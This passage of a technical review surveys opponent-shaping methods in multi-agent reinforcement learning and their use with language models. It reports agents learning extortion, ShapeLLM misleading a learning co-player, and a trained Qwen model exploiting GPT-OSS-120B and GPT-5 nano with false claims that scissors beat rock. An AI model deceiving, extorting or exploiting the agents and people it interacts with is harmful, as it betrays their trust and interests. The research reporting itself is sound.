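The sign of the extra term depends on how the interaction has gone for agent 1 and on whether its current action helps the co-player:

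| Agent 1's earlier advantages | Co-player's current advantage | Effect on agent 1's action | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More likely | Return a favour |
| Positive | Negative | Less likely | Avoid harming a good partner |
| Negative | Positive | Less likely | Withhold help |
| Negative | Negative | More likely | Retaliate |

This can produce tit-for-tat even from agents that begin by acting at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both cooperate half the time whatever has happened before, each averages −1.5 a round. Cooperating has an average advantage of −0.5 for the agent that does it and +1 for its co-player. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.96$, the modified advantage of cooperating in the second round is:

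| First round (agent 1, co-player) | Agent 1's advantage in it | Modified advantage of cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | +0.5 | +0.42 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1.5 | −3.26 |
| Defect, cooperate | +1.5 | +2.26 |
| Defect, defect | −0.5 | −1.42 |

Cooperation becomes more likely only when the co-player has just cooperated.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term has the same form as their new method's, apart from a scaling factor. Under a strong assumption about how the policy is parameterised, LOLA's shaping term is also a product of the two agents' advantages. The new method needs no second derivatives and, unlike LOQA, works with continuous actions, but it needs the co-player's rewards during training to estimate $A^2$.

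They also prove that the method leaves Nash equilibria unchanged, because every action an agent takes in equilibrium has an advantage of zero. This avoids LOLA's failure in the tandem game. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the extra term is zero there and can't move agents away from it.

In experiments, the agents learned to play something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with one another and with unconditional cooperators, and an agent that always defected couldn't exploit them. The hardest test was a version of Harvest with seven players, in which five copies of the trained agent faced two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the best alternative 0.94. Duque and colleagues followed the rules of an earlier contest and tested the best of ten training runs,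 so a typical run may do worse.

### Language models in three social dilemmas

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied Advantage Alignment to language models, for which LOLA would be impractical. They used three games, each lasting ten rounds:

- The iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models would not simply recall the game.
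- Split No-Comm, in which two agents propose how to divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to an agent, and both agents know all the values. If they ask for more than there is, they share it in proportion to their requests.
- Trust-and-Split, in which they divide ten coins. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, then both make proposals at the same time. They see the true hands and proposals before the next round.

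In Trust-and-Split, two honest agents that give all ten coins to whichever agent values them more each earn an average of 50 per round. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 to one agent and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning, each against a copy of itself. All of them became greedy in every game, although all had cooperated some of the time in the prisoner's dilemma at the start of training. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully but then proposed taking all the coins, so truthful messages did not indicate cooperation.

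They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, using eight random seeds. Instead of using a critic, they estimated advantages by comparing each game with others that had the same random events. Agents also played against earlier versions of themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with cooperators and lost to a defector only in the first round. The table gives average rewards per round in the other two games, with the first agent's reward first:

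| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment with a cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with a defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator with a defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Defector with itself | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

Against a defector, the trained agent earned almost as much as another defector would have. Its partner did better by cooperating than by defecting (102.7 against 86.5 in Split No-Comm). But the agent took advantage of unconditional cooperators, so it was not simply cooperative. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games.

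To test whether other models were exploitable, Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent by ordinary reinforcement learning against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They kept GPT-OSS-120B fixed and ran it at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the much smaller Qwen model began to win at Trust-and-Split. One of its tactics was to claim that scissors beat rock, and therefore that the coins were worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this claim and used its reasoning for arithmetic. GPT-5 nano also accepted similar claims, although that experiment had only one run. When the fixed opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, new learners found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

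In both splitting games, training failed on two of the eight seeds, which ended up greedy. The averages in the table include these failures. If the two failed seeds earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46, which is close to the maximum. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training, which led the agents to break the required format. Olmo3 7B, the only model they tried from another family, diverged in all three runs after about 400 steps and produced malformed output, though they had not retuned the settings for it.

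Without the Advantage Alignment term, agents became greedy in every run. A very large $\beta$ let agents increase the extra term by making their own advantages negative, so Piche and colleagues used the smallest value that reliably led agents away from greedy play.

### A built-in lean towards cooperation

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* offers a different explanation for why Advantage Alignment finds cooperative outcomes. With several agents, agent $i$'s extra term includes the advantages of every co-player $j$. Let $b^i$ be the average of agent $i$'s discounted sum of earlier advantages. The modified advantage then splits into

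$$A^{*,i}_t=A^i_t+\beta\gamma\,b^i\sum_{j\ne i}A^j_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k-b^i\Big)\sum_{j\ne i}A^j_t.$$

The last term depends on how the interaction has gone and produces reciprocity. The middle term favours actions that help other agents, regardless of how those agents have behaved, as long as $b^i$ is positive. If $\beta\gamma b^i=1$, the first two terms together are the same as training on the sum of everyone's rewards.

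With exact advantages, $b^i$ is zero. But a critic learns from past play, so it underestimates future returns while the policy is improving. The estimated advantages are then too high on average, which makes $b^i$ positive and pushes the agents towards cooperation. This effect fades as the critic's estimates become more accurate, but by then it may already have kept the agents from settling into mutual defection.

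The argument assumes that returns are rising. If agents start out fairly cooperative and their returns fall as they become greedy, the critic overestimates them, the bias $b^i$ becomes negative, and the same term favours actions that harm others. A designer can check for this by recording the average estimated advantage during training.

The experiments used InvestESG, a simulation in which companies can spend money to reduce climate risk and investors choose which companies to fund. The original settings hardly created a social dilemma, so the researchers made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective. Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than ordinary training, including versions that rewarded investors for supporting climate protection. It reached the same final climate risk with less spending, because companies spent mainly when the risk was rising. Training on summed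 rewards stopped finding the best outcome with more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment still found it in larger groups.

These results fit the explanation but don't test it directly, since no experiment removed only the lean. The methods also differed in how agents were trained. The Advantage Alignment companies shared one network, as did the investors, while the ordinary agents trained separately. The researchers chose whichever arrangement worked better for each method.

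The language-model experiments suggest that agents can learn to cooperate without a bias in the advantages. Piche and colleagues used no critic and compared each game with others from the same group, which makes the advantages average zero. Agents still learned to cooperate in six of the eight Trust-and-Split runs, so reciprocity alone can be enough.

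## Shaping co-players whose learning rule is unknown

LOLA and its successors need a model of how the co-player learns. An agent without such a model can still learn to shape co-players by trial and error, if it can play against learning co-players often enough. The agent treats a co-player's whole course of learning as one long game. At each move, it chooses a policy for the next episode, and the environment's response includes the co-player's update.

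Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, call this the meta-game, and the game played in each episode the inner game:

| Part of the meta-game | What it is |
|---|---|
| State | Both agents' policies in the previous inner episode, $(\theta^1_{k-1},\theta^2_{k-1})$ |
| Action | Agent 1's policy for the next inner episode, $\theta^1_k$ |
| Reward | Agent 1's return in that episode, $V^1(\theta^1_k,\theta^2_k)$ |
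| Transition | The co-player's update after the episode, by whatever rule it uses |
| Episode | $T$ inner episodes, starting with a new co-player |

Agent 1 learns a meta-policy, a rule for choosing its next inner policy, that maximises

$$\mathbb E\sum_{k=1}^{T}V^1(\theta^1_k,\theta^2_k).$$

An early loss can therefore be worthwhile if it moves the co-player towards a policy that gives agent 1 more reward later. LOLA accounts for one future update, whereas this method, M-FOS, accounted for 100 in small games and 16 in the Coin Game. M-FOS needs no second derivatives, because any ordinary learning algorithm can train the meta-policy. In small games, the meta-policy takes both agents' policies as input and outputs agent 1's next policy. In the Coin Game, where policies are large networks, it takes the previous episode's play as input and outputs a vector that adjusts a second network, which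 chooses the moves.

M-FOS can shape a co-player whose learning rule is unknown, but it must train against many co-players that use that rule. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) object in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that a shaper can rarely keep resetting a co-player to its starting point when their interests conflict.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

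A shaper that cares only about its own return will often learn extortion. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts, Press and Dyson discovered in 2012 that a player can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, even if it remembers only the previous round. An extortion strategy enforces

$$V^1-P=\chi\,(V^2-P),$$

where $V^1$ and $V^2$ are now average payoffs per round and $P$ is the payoff for mutual defection. The extortion factor $\chi$, which is greater than 1, is the amount the extorter gains for each unit the co-player gains.

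The strategy from the previous section that copies the co-player's last move with probability $r$, and otherwise defects, is an example. Take $r=0.8$ and the usual payoffs, with $P=-2$. If the co-player cooperates in a share $q$ of all rounds, in whatever pattern, the extorter cooperates in a share $0.8q$. The payoffs are then

$$V^1=-0.8q+2q-2=-2+1.2q,\qquad V^2=-q+1.6q-2=-2+0.6q.$$

Relative to mutual defection, the extorter always gains twice as much as its co-player, so $\chi=2$. The co-player's best reply is still to cooperate in every round, which gives the co-player −1.4 and the extorter −0.8. In general, $\chi=(2-r)/(2r-1)$. At $r=1$, the strategy is tit-for-tat and $\chi=1$. As $r$ falls towards one half, the co-player's gain from cooperating shrinks to zero.

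*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments that paired people with computer players. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extorting programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

Cooperating is the best reply only if the extorter's strategy is fixed. Lu and colleagues note that a co-player could overcome extortion if it knew the extorter can also change its policy, because it could then punish the extorter until the terms improve. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation in this way.

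### What M-FOS learned

In one test, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a co-player that sees M-FOS's next policy and plays the best reply to it. M-FOS averaged −0.71 a round, and the two players' payoffs, plotted against each other, lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. Lu and colleagues believe M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover extortion.

Against a naive learner, M-FOS did even better, earning −0.51 to the learner's −2.14. A fixed extortion strategy can't hold a co-player below −2 if the co-player replies optimally, because always defecting guarantees it at least −2. But a naive learner takes small steps, so it needs time to find its best reply. Suppose it changes its cooperation rate $q$ by 0.1 between episodes, in the direction of its gradient. If agent 1 defects throughout an episode when $q=1$, it gets 0 and the learner gets −3, and $q$ falls to 0.9.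 If agent 1 then plays tit-for-tat, both get −1.1 and $q$ returns to 1. Repeating this cycle gives agent 1 an average of −0.55 and the learner −2.05. M-FOS learned a similar cycle. It played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then switched repeatedly between an extortionate policy and defection.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, earning −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, so LOLA is vulnerable to a wider search than Foerster and colleagues tried. But the result depended on how Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy. They found the exploit with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to networks and keeps the best ones. When they used PPO instead, both agents earned about −1.02, which is close to mutual cooperation. The main reported figures use whichever method did better against each co-player.

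When two M-FOS agents train together, each is a learner in the other's meta-game, so neither has to assume that the other is naive. The outcome would still depend heavily on their starting policies. Lu and colleagues therefore began by pairing each agent only with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The pairs ended up close to tit-for-tat, scoring −1.01 each.

### Longer games and the memory they need

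In a longer game, a shaper has to remember what has happened both in the current episode and over all the episodes with the same co-player. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) calls the first history and the second context. An agent needs history to reciprocate and context to see how the co-player is learning. M-FOS splits them between two networks. Khan and colleagues' method, Shaper, uses a single recurrent network that keeps its memory across episodes until a new co-player arrives. They trained it with evolution strategies, which adjust the network according to how random variations of it perform.

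They compared Shaper with M-FOS and with Good Shepherd, an earlier shaper that has no memory of its own. One test was matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins 1 from the other if they match and loses 1 if they don't. The largest was a partially observed grid world called "IPD in the Matrix". Agents there collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix an agent holds sets its probability of cooperating when two agents meet. Each cell gives the shaper's reward and then the naive learner's, per round in the first two games and per episode in the third:

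| | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | IPD in the Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1 and −2.8 | 0.9 and −0.9 | 22.4 and 21.5 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 and −2.3 | 0.8 and −0.8 | 15.5 and 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0 and −1.3 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 16.2 and 24.4 |
| Two naive learners | −2.0 and −2.0 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 5.6 and 5.6 |

Shaper was highly exploitative in the simple dilemma, but in the grid world the naive learner earned about four times as much with Shaper as with another naive learner. Early on, Shaper picked up most of the coins, especially the "defect" coins. This left the learner with "cooperate" coins, which gave it some reward, so it learned to prefer them.

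Shaper benefits from remembering earlier episodes in some settings but not others. In matching pennies with two-round episodes, clearing its memory between episodes cut its reward from 0.5 to zero. With 100-round episodes, the reward stayed at 0.5, because one long episode provides enough information about the co-player. In a prisoner's dilemma where the co-player stopped learning after two episodes, Shaper with its memory intact detected the change and exploited the frozen policy, earning −0.8, compared with −1.25 when its memory was cleared.

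Khan and colleagues also found that the Coin Game is a poor test of shaping. An experienced agent can win by taking every coin before a beginner reaches it, so the beginner never learns anything. Good Shepherd matched Shaper there despite having no memory, because the positions of agents and coins often reveal who has just defected. M-FOS's score of 44 to −25 against a PPO learner in this game is therefore weak evidence of shaping. Zhou and colleagues likewise concluded that M-FOS suppressed its co-player's learning instead of steering it. A designer can check a game for this problem by testing whether a new learner still improves against an experienced agent that doesn't shape.

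### Why shaping by trial and error needs so many samples

A meta-game has far more states and actions than its inner game, because each state or action is a whole policy. Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, made the problem countable by storing each policy as a table with one entry for every pair of inner state and action, and rounding the entries to a grid. Their meta-policy learns by R-MAX, an algorithm that treats options it has rarely tried as if they paid the maximum. With $|\bar S|$ meta-states and $|\bar A|$ meta-actions, the number of steps on which it falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best policy in the rounded game is, ignoring logarithmic factors, at most of order

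$$\frac{|\bar S|^2\,|\bar A|}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}.$$

Suppose each table entry can take ten values. In single-round matching pennies, a policy has two entries, so there are $10^2$ meta-actions. A meta-state contains both players' policies, so there are $10^4$ meta-states and the bound's numerator is $10^{10}$. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with five situations and two actions, a policy has ten entries and the numerator is $10^{50}$. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by a million.

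A meta-policy can take recent play as input instead of whole policies, but the bound then grows exponentially with the number of steps recorded. In matching pennies, each extra step multiplies the bound by 16. Fung and colleagues report experiments consistent with this factor, although they used only three seeds and records of two to four steps. They also had to reduce the meta-action to a choice between heads and tails, because the version that takes whole policies as input didn't fit in memory even for this game.

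The bound is an upper limit for an algorithm that learns about each cell of the grid separately. M-FOS and Shaper can learn only because their neural networks generalise between similar policies. A shaper may therefore need fewer samples than the bound, but the result still gives designers good reason to keep the co-player's policy and the record of play small.

### ShapeLLM: one language model shaping another

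*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025) adapts this approach to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, and each named its move with a single token. The naive learner updated its weights by PPO after every 20-round episode. The shaper, ShapeLLM, updated only after each trial of five episodes, to maximise its reward over the whole trial. Its prompt gave the last round's moves and a count of each outcome so far in the trial, such as how often both players had cooperated. These counts replace the memory in Shaper's recurrent network.

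After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average rewards per round, over five seeds for the shaping experiments:

| Game | Two naive learners | ShapeLLM | Its co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

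In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its co-player gets nothing. An extorter can't get more than 3.67 against a co-player that replies optimally, because above that the co-player would get less than the 1 it can guarantee by defecting. ShapeLLM got 3.96, so its co-player can't have learned its best reply. The co-player in matching pennies didn't learn its best reply either, since playing at random would have raised its average from −0.99 to zero. These two results show that a shaper can mislead a learner over a limited period of training, but not that the learner would stay misled if training continued.

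The result in chicken is more stable. A player who goes straight while the other swerves gets 3 and the other gets 1, but if both go straight, each gets −5. Pairs of naive learners settled on one going straight and the other swerving, but which one went straight varied between runs, so each player's average over all runs was 2. ShapeLLM went straight early in training, and its co-player learned to swerve, which is the best reply to a player that always goes straight.

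In the stag hunt, shaping helps both players. Each gets 4 if they hunt stag together, but a player that hunts stag alone gets nothing. A player that hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. Pairs of naive learners settled on hare in 90% of runs, whereas pairs with a shaper always learned to hunt stag. In the other cooperative case, both players cooperated after the researchers doubled the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. This shows that a shaper given extra reward for mutual cooperation can teach it, but not that a selfish shaper would. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' rewards failed, because the shaper then did best by cooperating whatever the co-player did, so the co-player could defect without losing the shaper's cooperation.

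The shaper's extra information doesn't explain its success, since a naive learner that received counts of the outcomes in the current episode still ended up in mutual defection. In the game of chicken, such a learner seemed to gain an advantage, but the advantage vanished when the researchers changed its co-player's action labels, which also changed the co-player's initial behavior. ShapeLLM succeeded against co-players with several different initial policies. The experiments cover only one small model and games with two actions, so they don't show whether larger models, or agents that can talk, are easier or harder to shape.

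### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

If selfish shapers learn extortion, two of them with fixed strategies will end up defecting against each other. Suppose each player cooperates with probability 0.8 after the other cooperates and always defects after the other defects. Their long-run cooperation rates $p$ and $q$ then satisfy $p=0.8q$ and $q=0.8p$, so both are zero. The outcome can change if both players keep learning.

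Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues made this argument in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2025), about agents whose training covers several of their co-players' updates. Weis and colleagues summarise it in three steps:

1. The best strategy against a naive learner is extortion, so an agent that meets naive learners learns to extort instead of always defecting.
2. When two extorters meet, each shapes the other's learning towards more cooperation.
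3. A population that mixes naive learners with learning-aware agents supplies both pressures.

A small calculation shows why the second step can work. Let both players start by cooperating and then copy each other with probabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$. Player 2's discounted return is

$$V^2=\frac{1+2\gamma r_1-\gamma r_2}{1-\gamma^2 r_1r_2}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma}.$$

Differentiating shows that player 2 gains by raising $r_2$ whenever $\gamma r_1$ is above one half. At $\gamma=0.96$, this holds for every extorter with $r_1$ above 0.52. If both players start at 0.8, each has a return of −45.7. If player 2 moves to full tit-for-tat, its return rises to −44.0 and player 1's rises more, to −41.8. Player 1 then also gains by moving to tit-for-tat, and when both play it, each gets −25.

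The same calculation shows that if one player's $r$ is below 0.52, the other does better by copying less, and both drift towards defection. The argument also does not apply to chicken, where a concession by one player gives the other no reason to concede. This is why two LOLA agents averaged −86 each in Lu and colleagues' version of the game, where a crash has a payoff of −100.

### In-context inference instead of separate learners

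M-FOS and related methods divide agents into naive learners that update often and shapers that update rarely. Weis and colleagues argued in February 2026 that this division is unnecessary. An agent that adapts within an episode can take the place of the naive learner, and weight updates between episodes let it learn to extort other agents that adapt.

The agents were small recurrent networks trained on a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, in which mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of 1 and mutual defection a reward of 0. Each agent played half of its episodes against another learning agent and the other half against fixed strategies that remember only the previous round, with their five probabilities of cooperating chosen at random. Agents weren't told whom they were playing and had to infer it from the moves.

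Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method with a critic. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network $p$ to predict the next action, observation and reward from the history $h$. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the return $\hat Q$ of each action. It then chooses according to

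$$\pi(a\mid h)\propto p(a\mid h)\,e^{\beta\hat Q(h,a)},$$

which makes actions with higher estimates more likely. PPI retrains the network on the resulting games and repeats the process 30 times.

Both algorithms reached cooperation, over ten seeds. Two changes to the training made agents defect instead:

- **Identifying the co-player.** Each agent received the probabilities of a fixed opponent, or a marker if the opponent was another learner. It no longer had to work out from the moves whom it faced, so it could defect against learners without adapting to them.
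- **Removing the fixed strategies.** Agents trained only with another learner had no reason to learn to adapt to different co-players. For PPI, the researchers also replaced the data used to pretrain the network with random moves, so this test changed two things at once.

They then tested the proposed mechanism one step at a time, using PPI:

1. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify each one during an episode and switch to the best reply.
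2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by making it cooperate more than the new agent did.
3. Two agents that had learned extortion in this way then trained against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation within episodes, and their weight updates made the change permanent.

These tests support the explanation well for PPI but less well for A2C. A2C agents also learned to adapt and then to exploit an agent that adapts, but the exploitation was irregular and looked more like a complex adversarial trick than extortion. In the third step, pairs at first moved towards cooperation, but depending on the seed, some later collapsed into defection. Weis and colleagues prove that PPI has stable points under certain assumptions, but they do not prove that these points are cooperative.

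They suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, because they adapt to their context and train on varied data. The experiments make this a reasonable hypothesis, but they don't test it. The agents chose between two actions, faced one co-player at a time and used networks with 128 memory units. The random strategies covered every way of playing that depends only on the last round, whereas the fixed partners in a language model's training will cover its possible co-players much less completely. Deployed agents may also know whose agent they are dealing with, and identifying the co-player was one of the changes that led to defection in the experiments.

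Piche and colleagues found that language models became greedy when trained against copies of themselves. This is consistent with the hypothesis because their training lacked a mixed population, and it matches the test without fixed strategies. A direct test would be to add varied fixed partners to the same training and check whether the models still become greedy.

### Returning good and harm within an episode

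Zhou and colleagues avoid both the meta-game and the mixed population by giving the agent an extra reward for reciprocating. Their agent, called a Reciprocator, measures how each action changes the other agent's expected return:

$$I^{i\to j}_t=Q^j(s_t,\mathbf a_t)-\mathbb E_{\tilde a^i\sim\pi^i}\,Q^j(s_t,\tilde a^i,a^{-i}_t).$$

This is the return agent $j$ can expect after agent $i$'s action, minus what it could expect on average from agent $i$'s policy. Unlike the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, it distinguishes help from harm. The Reciprocator, agent 1, keeps a running balance of what it owes agent 2 and receives an added reward $c_t$:

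$$B_t=B_{t-1}+I^{2\to1}_t-I^{1\to2}_t,\qquad c_t=B_{t-1}\,I^{1\to2}_t.$$

The Reciprocator gets more reward for helping when the balance is positive and for doing harm when the balance is negative. The product resembles the extra term in Advantage Alignment, but returning a favour or a harm moves the Reciprocator's balance back toward zero, so the agent doesn't keep rewarding or punishing indefinitely.

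In a prisoner's dilemma where both players cooperate half the time, cooperating is worth +1 to the other player and defecting −1, counting only immediate effects. If agent 2 cooperates in the first round while the Reciprocator defects, the balance becomes $1-(-1)=2$. In the second round, cooperating then adds 2 to the Reciprocator's reward and defecting subtracts 2. This difference of 4 outweighs the 1 that the Reciprocator gives up by cooperating. If agent 2 had defected while the Reciprocator cooperated, the balance would be −2, and retaliating would add 2 to the Reciprocator's reward.

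The Reciprocator works without knowing the co-player's learning rule and without repeated fresh starts, but it must observe the full state, everyone's actions and everyone's rewards. It uses these observations to learn to estimate the co-player's returns. It bases its baseline on many past episodes, because a baseline that followed the co-player's latest behavior would be easy to manipulate.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Reciprocators reached near-cooperative payoffs with every co-player tested. Against a naive learner, a Reciprocator earned −1.03 a round and the learner earned −1.06. Against M-FOS, the Reciprocator earned −1.06 and M-FOS earned slightly more, at −0.98. In the Coin Game, a naive learner collected a higher proportion of its own coins with a Reciprocator than with M-FOS, and did so after far fewer episodes. Two Reciprocators playing each other also learned to take mainly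 their own coins.

Cooperation was less steady when agents learned from sampled play. Once a naive learner cooperates all the time, its cooperation no longer differs from its average behavior, so the measured influence falls to zero. The Reciprocator then has little reason to reciprocate, so it starts to defect. The learner responds by defecting more, which makes its actions informative again, and the Reciprocator returns to cooperation. A designer also has to set the weight of the added reward by hand. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the method in the longer grid games that Khan and colleagues recommend, where a favour may take many steps to be returned.

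## Paying and penalising other agents

A Reciprocator adds only to its own reward, but in other designs agents pay or fine one another. The designer has to decide who bears the cost, how much reward an agent may give, and whether it may also take reward away. The agents have to learn which actions are worth paying for.

### An extra action for giving reward

The simplest design adds a "give reward" action to the actions an agent already has. Unlike the key in the hidden-gifts task, which helps only if the recipient finds and uses it, such a gift raises the recipient's reward at once. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in Harvest with ten agents. The action split a gift of 1 equally among all agents within range of a beam. They compared three ways of funding gifts:

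- Zero-sum: the giver loses what it gives.
- Fixed budget: each agent can give away 40 per episode, at no cost to itself, but can't keep any of it.
- Replenishable budget: an agent starts with nothing to give and gains 1 for every two apples it collects.

Budgets add new reward to the game, so agents might do well by exchanging gifts instead of managing the apples. Zero-sum gifts don't change the total reward, but each one immediately reduces the giver's own. Agents could also tag others with a second beam, which removed the target for 25 steps, but they couldn't fine each other.

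All the groups ended up with similar returns, because agents learned to tag one another often enough that fewer of them harvested at once. But returns in the two budget groups, and in a group without gifts, first collapsed between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, as agents stripped the patches. Returns for agents with zero-sum gifts dipped only slightly, and these agents reached their final performance nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

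Much of this benefit didn't come from paying for restraint. The agents explored by acting at random, so they sometimes gave by accident and lost reward if another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup believe agents learned to tag others partly to avoid this loss, and so could already aim well when they needed to protect the apples. They also found some evidence of restraint. When they disabled both beams without retraining, they saw that agents trained with zero-sum gifts had become greedy more slowly than the rest.

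Agents in every group had almost stopped giving by the end of training. An agent does best by keeping its own reward while others give theirs away, and these agents couldn't tell one another apart, so they couldn't favour a past giver. Temporary gifts can still have a lasting effect if the game has several equilibria. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses gifts during training to guide selfish agents to a better equilibrium, which they then have no reason to leave.

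### Why ordinary learning struggles

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, an agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever, or for walking to the door when nobody pulls it, so the best total is 9. Without payments, the agent at the lever gets −1, so neither agent has an incentive to pull it.

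Suppose agent A can give a reward of 2 to agent B after seeing B pull. The gift lowers A's reward by 2 and comes too late to change B's action in that step, but it makes B more likely to pull in later episodes, after B has updated its policy. A's own update credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, so giving has a negative advantage, and A learns to stop giving before it has seen the benefit.

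In Yang and colleagues' experiments, agents with an action for rewarding other agents sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely over 20 runs. LOLA agents with the same action also succeeded only sometimes.

### Learning through the recipient's update

Yang and colleagues' own method, LIO, separates paying from acting. Each agent has an ordinary policy and also an incentive function, a network with its own parameters $\omega^i$. One round of training has five steps:

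1. The agents play an episode. After seeing the others' actions, agent $i$'s incentive function gives each co-player $j$ a payment $m^{ij}$ between zero and a fixed maximum.
2. Agent $j$ adds the payments to its reward from the environment, so its total is $r^j+\sum_{i\ne j}m^{ij}$.
3. Agent $j$ updates its policy with a step of size $\delta$. Its return $G^j_t$ now depends on the incentive parameters:

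$$\hat\theta^j=\theta^j+\delta\sum_t\nabla_{\theta^j}\log\pi^j(a^j_t\mid o^j_t)\,G^j_t(\omega).$$

4. The agents play a new episode with their updated policies.
5. Agent $i$ changes $\omega^i$ to increase its own environmental return in the new episode, $\hat V^i$, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first:

$$J^i=\hat V^i-\lambda\,\mathbb E\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{j\ne i}m^{ij}_t.$$

The payments affect $\hat V^i$ only by changing what the co-players learned. The chain rule therefore gives

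$$\nabla_{\omega^i}\hat V^i=\sum_{j\ne i}\big(\nabla_{\omega^i}\hat\theta^j\big)^\top\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}\hat V^i.$$

The first factor measures how the payments changed the co-player's parameters. It comes from differentiating step 3:

$$\nabla_{\omega^i}\hat\theta^j=\delta\sum_t\nabla_{\theta^j}\log\pi^j(a^j_t\mid o^j_t)\,\big(\nabla_{\omega^i}G^j_t\big)^\top.$$

The second factor measures how those parameters affect agent $i$'s return. It is the usual policy gradient for agent $j$, but with agent $i$'s return in place of agent $j$'s. Both LIO and LOLA differentiate through a co-player's learning step. But a LOLA agent shapes its co-player through its own actions and predicts the co-player's update in advance, while a LIO agent doesn't need to use its actions for shaping and waits until the co-player has actually updated.

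Suppose the recipient pulls a lever with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\phi})$, where $\phi$ is its only parameter. Pulling costs it 1, brings it a payment $m$, and is worth 10 to the giver. The recipient's expected reward is $p(m-1)$, so with a step of 1 its update is

$$\hat\phi=\phi+p(1-p)(m-1).$$

At $p=0.5$ and $m=1$, the recipient doesn't change its policy, because the payment exactly covers its cost. Raising the payment by one unit would raise $\hat\phi$ by $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. Each unit of $\hat\phi$ is worth $10\times0.25=2.5$ to the giver, so the giver would gain $0.25\times2.5=0.625$. The expected payment is $pm$, so raising $m$ by one unit would cost the giver 0.5 at $\lambda=1$. The gain exceeds the cost, so the giver raises its offer.

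Whether the gain exceeds the cost depends on how often the recipient pulls. If the recipient pulls 10% of the time, the gain is 0.08 and the cost is 0.1, so the giver lowers the payment before it can work. If the recipient pulls 90% of the time, the gain is still 0.08 but the cost is 0.9, so the giver lowers the payment because it has little left to gain. With these numbers, the payment rises only when $p$ is between about 0.13 and 0.59.

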